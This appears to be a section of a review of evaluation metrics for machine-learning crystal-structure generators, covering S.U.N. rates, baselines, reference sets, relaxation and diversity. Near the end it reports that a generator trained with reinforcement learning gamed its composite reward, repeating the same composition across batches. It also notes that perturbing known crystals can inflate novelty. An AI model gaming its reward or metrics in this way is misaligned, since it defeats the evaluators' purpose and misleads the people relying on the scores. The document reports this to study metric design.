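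### Baselines without machine learning

Novelty is close to zero for the database samples because Alexandria is one of the databases that make up LeMat-Bulk. The sample of crystals already made is a more useful baseline. Nothing in it is new, yet 2.3 per cent of it passes every M.S.U.N. filter, a higher rate than five of the twelve generators achieve. Perhaps some of the crystals that pass are missing from the reference set, or the matching program failed to recognise them. An M.S.U.N. rate of 2 per cent is therefore weak evidence that a generator discovers anything new.

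Random enumeration needs no trained generator. It fills the sites of known crystal arrangements with randomly chosen elements whose charges balance, and keeps the results that CHGNet, another network that estimates energies, estimates to be within 0.1 eV of the hull. Its M.S.U.N. rate is 14.1 per cent, second to MatterGen's 15.8. The gap is 43 crystals, about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

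MatterGen may still have learned something, because the energy filter removed the worst of the random crystals before the benchmark counted them. The table doesn't show how many attempts that took, and MatterGen might do much better with the same filter. But anyone who wants a list of candidates can apply an energy filter to crystals from any source, so the comparison is a fair test of whether a generator is worth training.

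Random enumeration does even better when the evaluation first relaxes the crystals, moving their atoms to the nearest resting position. The developers relaxed all the crystals with one of the energy networks and scored them with the same network. Random enumeration then had an M.S.U.N. rate of 26.5 per cent, higher than all twelve generators, while MatterGen had 21.7 per cent.

Ion substitution takes known stable compounds and swaps some of their ions for chemically similar ones. It has the opposite profile, with excellent stability but almost no novelty, because LeMat-Bulk already contains nearly all the structures it produces. The developers conclude that the conflict between stability and novelty arises in materials search generally, not only with neural networks.

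### The case for a single number

Precision and recall cannot rank models with opposite faults until someone decides how much each fault matters. In a search for new stable materials, the goal settles this, because known stable crystals and new unstable ones are both useless. *CrystalReasoner* (2026), a paper on generating crystals with requested properties, argues that the S.U.N. rate is the score closest to the yield of a screening campaign. A laboratory that examines 100 crystals from each model can expect about 16 useful candidates from MatterGen, 9 from PLaID++ and 2 from LLaMat2-CIF, if both stable and metastable crystals count as useful.

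The composite also contains information that the separate rates lack. In MatterGen's sample, 36.5 per cent of the crystals are stable or metastable and 70.5 per cent are novel, so the overlap could be anywhere from 7 to 36.5 per cent. If the two properties were independent, it would be about 26 per cent, but only 15.9 per cent of the crystals pass every filter, because novel crystals tend to be less stable.

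A composite score also makes cheating harder. Karmush and colleagues point out that moving the atoms of a known crystal far enough makes it count as novel. Most such crystals would fail the stability filter, so they recommend reading novelty together with stability.

The way a composite combines its parts matters as much as the choice of parts. Suppose two generators each make 100 different crystals.

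- Model E makes 50 copies of known stable crystals and 50 new crystals that are unstable.
- Model F makes 30 new stable crystals and 70 copies of known unstable ones.

| Score | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 50% | 30% |
| Unique | 100% | 100% |
| Novel | 50% | 30% |
| Average of the three | 66.7% | 53.3% |
| Share that pass all three | 0% | 30% |

Model E scores well on the average, although it makes no usable crystals. The average can be high when some crystals are stable and others are novel, whereas the pass-all rate counts only crystals that are both.

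The reversal also happens with the benchmark's own figures. Ion substitution averages 59.8 per cent across the shares of crystals that are stable or metastable, unique, and novel, and PLaID++ averages 58.6 per cent. But 8.6 per cent of PLaID++'s crystals pass every filter, against 1.2 per cent for ion substitution. Random enumeration also has a higher average than MatterGen, 69.2 per cent against 67.4, but a smaller share of its crystals pass every filter, 14.2 per cent against 15.9.

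### Which filter the crystals failed

Crystal-GFN and the Alexandria sample both have S.U.N. and M.S.U.N. rates of 0.0. All of Crystal-GFN's valid crystals are novel, and none is stable or metastable. The Alexandria sample has no novel crystals, but nearly 30 per cent of it is stable or metastable. A developer would need to improve stability in a generator with the first fault and novelty in one with the second.

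Among the trained models, WyFormer and LLaMat2-CIF also have nearly equal M.S.U.N. rates, at 2.2 and 2.1 per cent, but WyFormer makes more than twice as many novel crystals and fewer than half as many metastable ones. The image generators with equal FIDs had opposite faults in the same way, even though S.U.N. is calculated from explicit rules.

*Crys-JEPA* shows the same effect in 100,000 crystals pooled from ten generators. It sorted the crystals by their distance from the training data, using fingerprints like those used for precision. As it included crystals farther from the training data, stability fell and novelty rose, but the S.U.N. rate barely moved. A generator could therefore copy much more of its training data, or produce many more unstable crystals, with little change in its composite score.

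The simplest remedy is to publish the count after each filter. PLaID++ starts with 1,689 metastable crystals, and removing 382 duplicates and then 1,113 known crystals leaves 194. MatterGen starts with only 900, and removing 13 duplicates and 492 known crystals leaves 395. Zhou and colleagues treat S.U.N. as a summary and recommend reporting the separate stable, unique and novel rates wherever possible.

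### Thresholds, reference sets and definitions

Stability depends on which materials are already known. In the example with elements A and B, suppose the reference set also contains A₂B, with a formation energy of −0.9 eV per atom. The atoms of A₃B could now form A₂B and pure A, with an average energy of ¾ × (−0.9), or −0.675. The proposed crystal hasn't changed, but its energy above the hull rises from 0.05 to 0.225, and it no longer counts as metastable.

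The developers of *LeMat-GenBench* measured this effect by repeating the evaluation with the much smaller MP-20 dataset as the reference.

| Generator | S.U.N., MP-20 | M.S.U.N., MP-20 | S.U.N., LeMat-Bulk | M.S.U.N., LeMat-Bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLaID++ | 11.3% | 25.2% | 0.9% | 7.8% |
| MatterGen | 3.7% | 26.4% | 0.1% | 15.8% |
| DiffCSP | 4.1% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Crystal-GFN | 5.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

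Crystal-GFN has the second-highest S.U.N. rate of the twelve generators against MP-20 but a rate of zero against LeMat-Bulk. The sum of the S.U.N. and M.S.U.N. rates is higher for PLaID++ than for MatterGen against MP-20 (36.5 versus 30.1 per cent) but lower against LeMat-Bulk (8.6 versus 15.9 per cent). PLaID++'s training directly rewarded S.U.N. relative to MP-20, which may explain part of its advantage there. LeMat-Bulk, the larger reference set, is better for judging discovery, since a crystal's absence from a small database doesn't make it new.

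Relaxation can change the results as much as the reference set does. It raised DiffCSP's M.S.U.N. rate from 8.2 to 19.4 per cent, and the share of stable crystals from ADiT, a generator for both molecules and crystals, from 0.1 to 17.6 per cent. These generators had placed many atoms slightly wrongly, and relaxation corrected them. But relaxation also made some known crystals look new. Novelty rose from 0.0 to 4.6 per cent for the Alexandria sample and from 3.7 to 13.6 per cent for the crystals already made. Known crystals that shift a little during relaxation often stay metastable, so the stability filter doesn't remove them, and the M.S.U.N. rate of the crystals already made rose from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent.

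Negishi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling*, criticise the all-or-nothing stability threshold. With a limit of 0.1 eV, a crystal at 0.11 eV fails just as one at 1.0 eV does, and about 20 per cent of the crystals in the Materials Project database that chemists have made lie above the limit. The usual matching program compares the structures of two crystals only if they have exactly the same chemical composition, so in practice uniqueness and novelty mostly measure whether the formula is new.

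They also found that uniqueness depends on the order of the samples. Suppose crystal 1 matches crystal 2, and crystal 2 matches crystal 3, but crystals 1 and 3 are slightly too different to match. The program counts a crystal as unique if it matches none of the earlier ones. In the order 1, 2, 3, only the first is unique, so uniqueness is 1/3. In the order 1, 3, 2, the first two are unique, so uniqueness is 2/3. The effect was tiny in practice, since uniqueness stayed between 0.9940 and 0.9947 when they shuffled 10,000 real samples.

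Negishi and colleagues replace the three yes-or-no tests with scores between 0 and 1 and multiply them:

$$\text{cSUN} = \text{cS}^{\,w_S}\cdot \text{cU}^{\,w_U}\cdot \text{cN}^{\,w_N}$$

Here cS falls steadily from 1 on the hull to 0 at about 0.43 eV above it. cU is the average distance to the other generated crystals, and cN is the distance to the nearest training crystal. The weights set how much each part matters. A crystal that scores zero on one part still scores zero overall, but one that falls just short on a part gets partial credit.

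With the yes-or-no version of the score, real test crystals from MP-20 scored higher than all seven generators. With the continuous version and equal weights, the generators MatterGen and Chemeleon2 scored higher than the real crystals. Raising the weight on stability moved the real crystals back up the ranking. The continuous score thus avoids an arbitrary cut-off but introduces three weights that need to be justified.

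Papers from 2026 also define the composite differently. *GLASS* (2026) follows the benchmark and counts only crystals between 0 and 0.1 eV towards M.S.U.N., while *Retaining intermediate element identities enables longer training to improve crystal discovery* (2026) also counts stable crystals. The second paper relaxes its own crystals before scoring but copies the other generators' results from the benchmark, so part of any difference in scores may come from relaxation.

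*GLASS* also separates the share of valid crystals that are novel from the share of all samples that are both valid and novel. Only 10.5 per cent of LLaMat3-CIF's samples are valid and novel, but 68 per cent of its valid crystals are novel, close to MatterGen's 74 per cent.

In *Inverse Materials Design via Joint Generation of Crystal Structures*, Okuda, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) found that 27.7 per cent of their baseline generator's crystals were stable, unique and novel, but only 14.0 per cent also had a valid composition. Composition checks reject some well-known materials, so the lower figure may leave out some good candidates.

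The choice of reference set is also unsettled. *Let CSP Be Your ANCHOR* (2026) reports that about 73 per cent of the crystals from its three generators were valid, unique and novel. But when stability was measured against the LeMat-Bulk hull, none counted towards S.U.N. and only 2.9 to 3.1 per cent towards M.S.U.N. The paper's main comparison with other generators uses the easier MP-20 hull.

More recent generators have higher scores than the original twelve. In October, *Orbitol* (Žugec, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2026) reported an M.S.U.N. rate of 19.0 per cent for its generator, with stable crystals included, and 18.1 per cent for the next best, SGEquiDiff. Both build symmetry into the crystals they generate. The gap is smaller than the chance variation expected between two samples of 2,500. When each crystal also had to keep the requested symmetry after relaxation, Orbitol's rate fell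 to 13.8 per cent, and a different generator, SGFM, came second with 10.8.

### Diversity among the crystals that pass

Crystals that pass every filter may still cover a narrow range. MatterGen has the highest M.S.U.N. rate of the twelve and the lowest score for variety of elements, 0.64 against 0.75 for Crystal-GFN. It scores 0.14 for variety of symmetry, compared with 0.50 for WyFormer and 0.71 for the crystals already made. Someone who wants a wide range of candidates could reasonably prefer a generator with a lower composite score.

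*CrystalAR* (2026), which presents another generator, notes that a crystal can be new and still reuse a structural template from the training data. For example, a new pair of elements in the arrangement of table salt would count as novel. The paper therefore also measures whether the template is new, which is a stricter test.

Training a generator on the composite score makes the loss of diversity much worse. Negishi and colleagues trained Chemeleon2 with reinforcement learning, using either the ordinary S.U.N. score or their continuous version of it as the reward, and then generated 10,000 crystals with each model.

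| Reward during training | S.U.N. score | Continuous score | Different compositions | Copies of the commonest composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemeleon2's original reward | 0.265 | 0.170 | 6,807 | 37 |
| S.U.N. | 0.427 | 0.309 | 4,067 | 611 |
| Continuous, equal weights | 0.048 | 0.540 | 287 | 900 |
| Continuous, ten times the weight on uniqueness | 0.395 | 0.564 | 1,980 | 147 |

Training on the continuous score with equal weights more than tripled that score, but the model generated only 287 compositions, and 900 of its crystals were CsHg₅. The reward compared each crystal only with the others in its batch of 160, so the model learned to vary its output within a batch and repeat itself across batches. Increasing the weight on uniqueness restored some variety, but the output was still far less varied than with the original reward. Negishi and colleagues tested only one generator and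 one training method, so other set-ups may behave differently.

A composite score can also rise for reasons its name doesn't suggest. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) raised the share of metastable, unique and novel crystals from 13.4 to 45.5 per cent in its own evaluation. A reward that covered neither uniqueness nor novelty raised the share to 39.3 per cent, which is about 80 per cent of the full gain.
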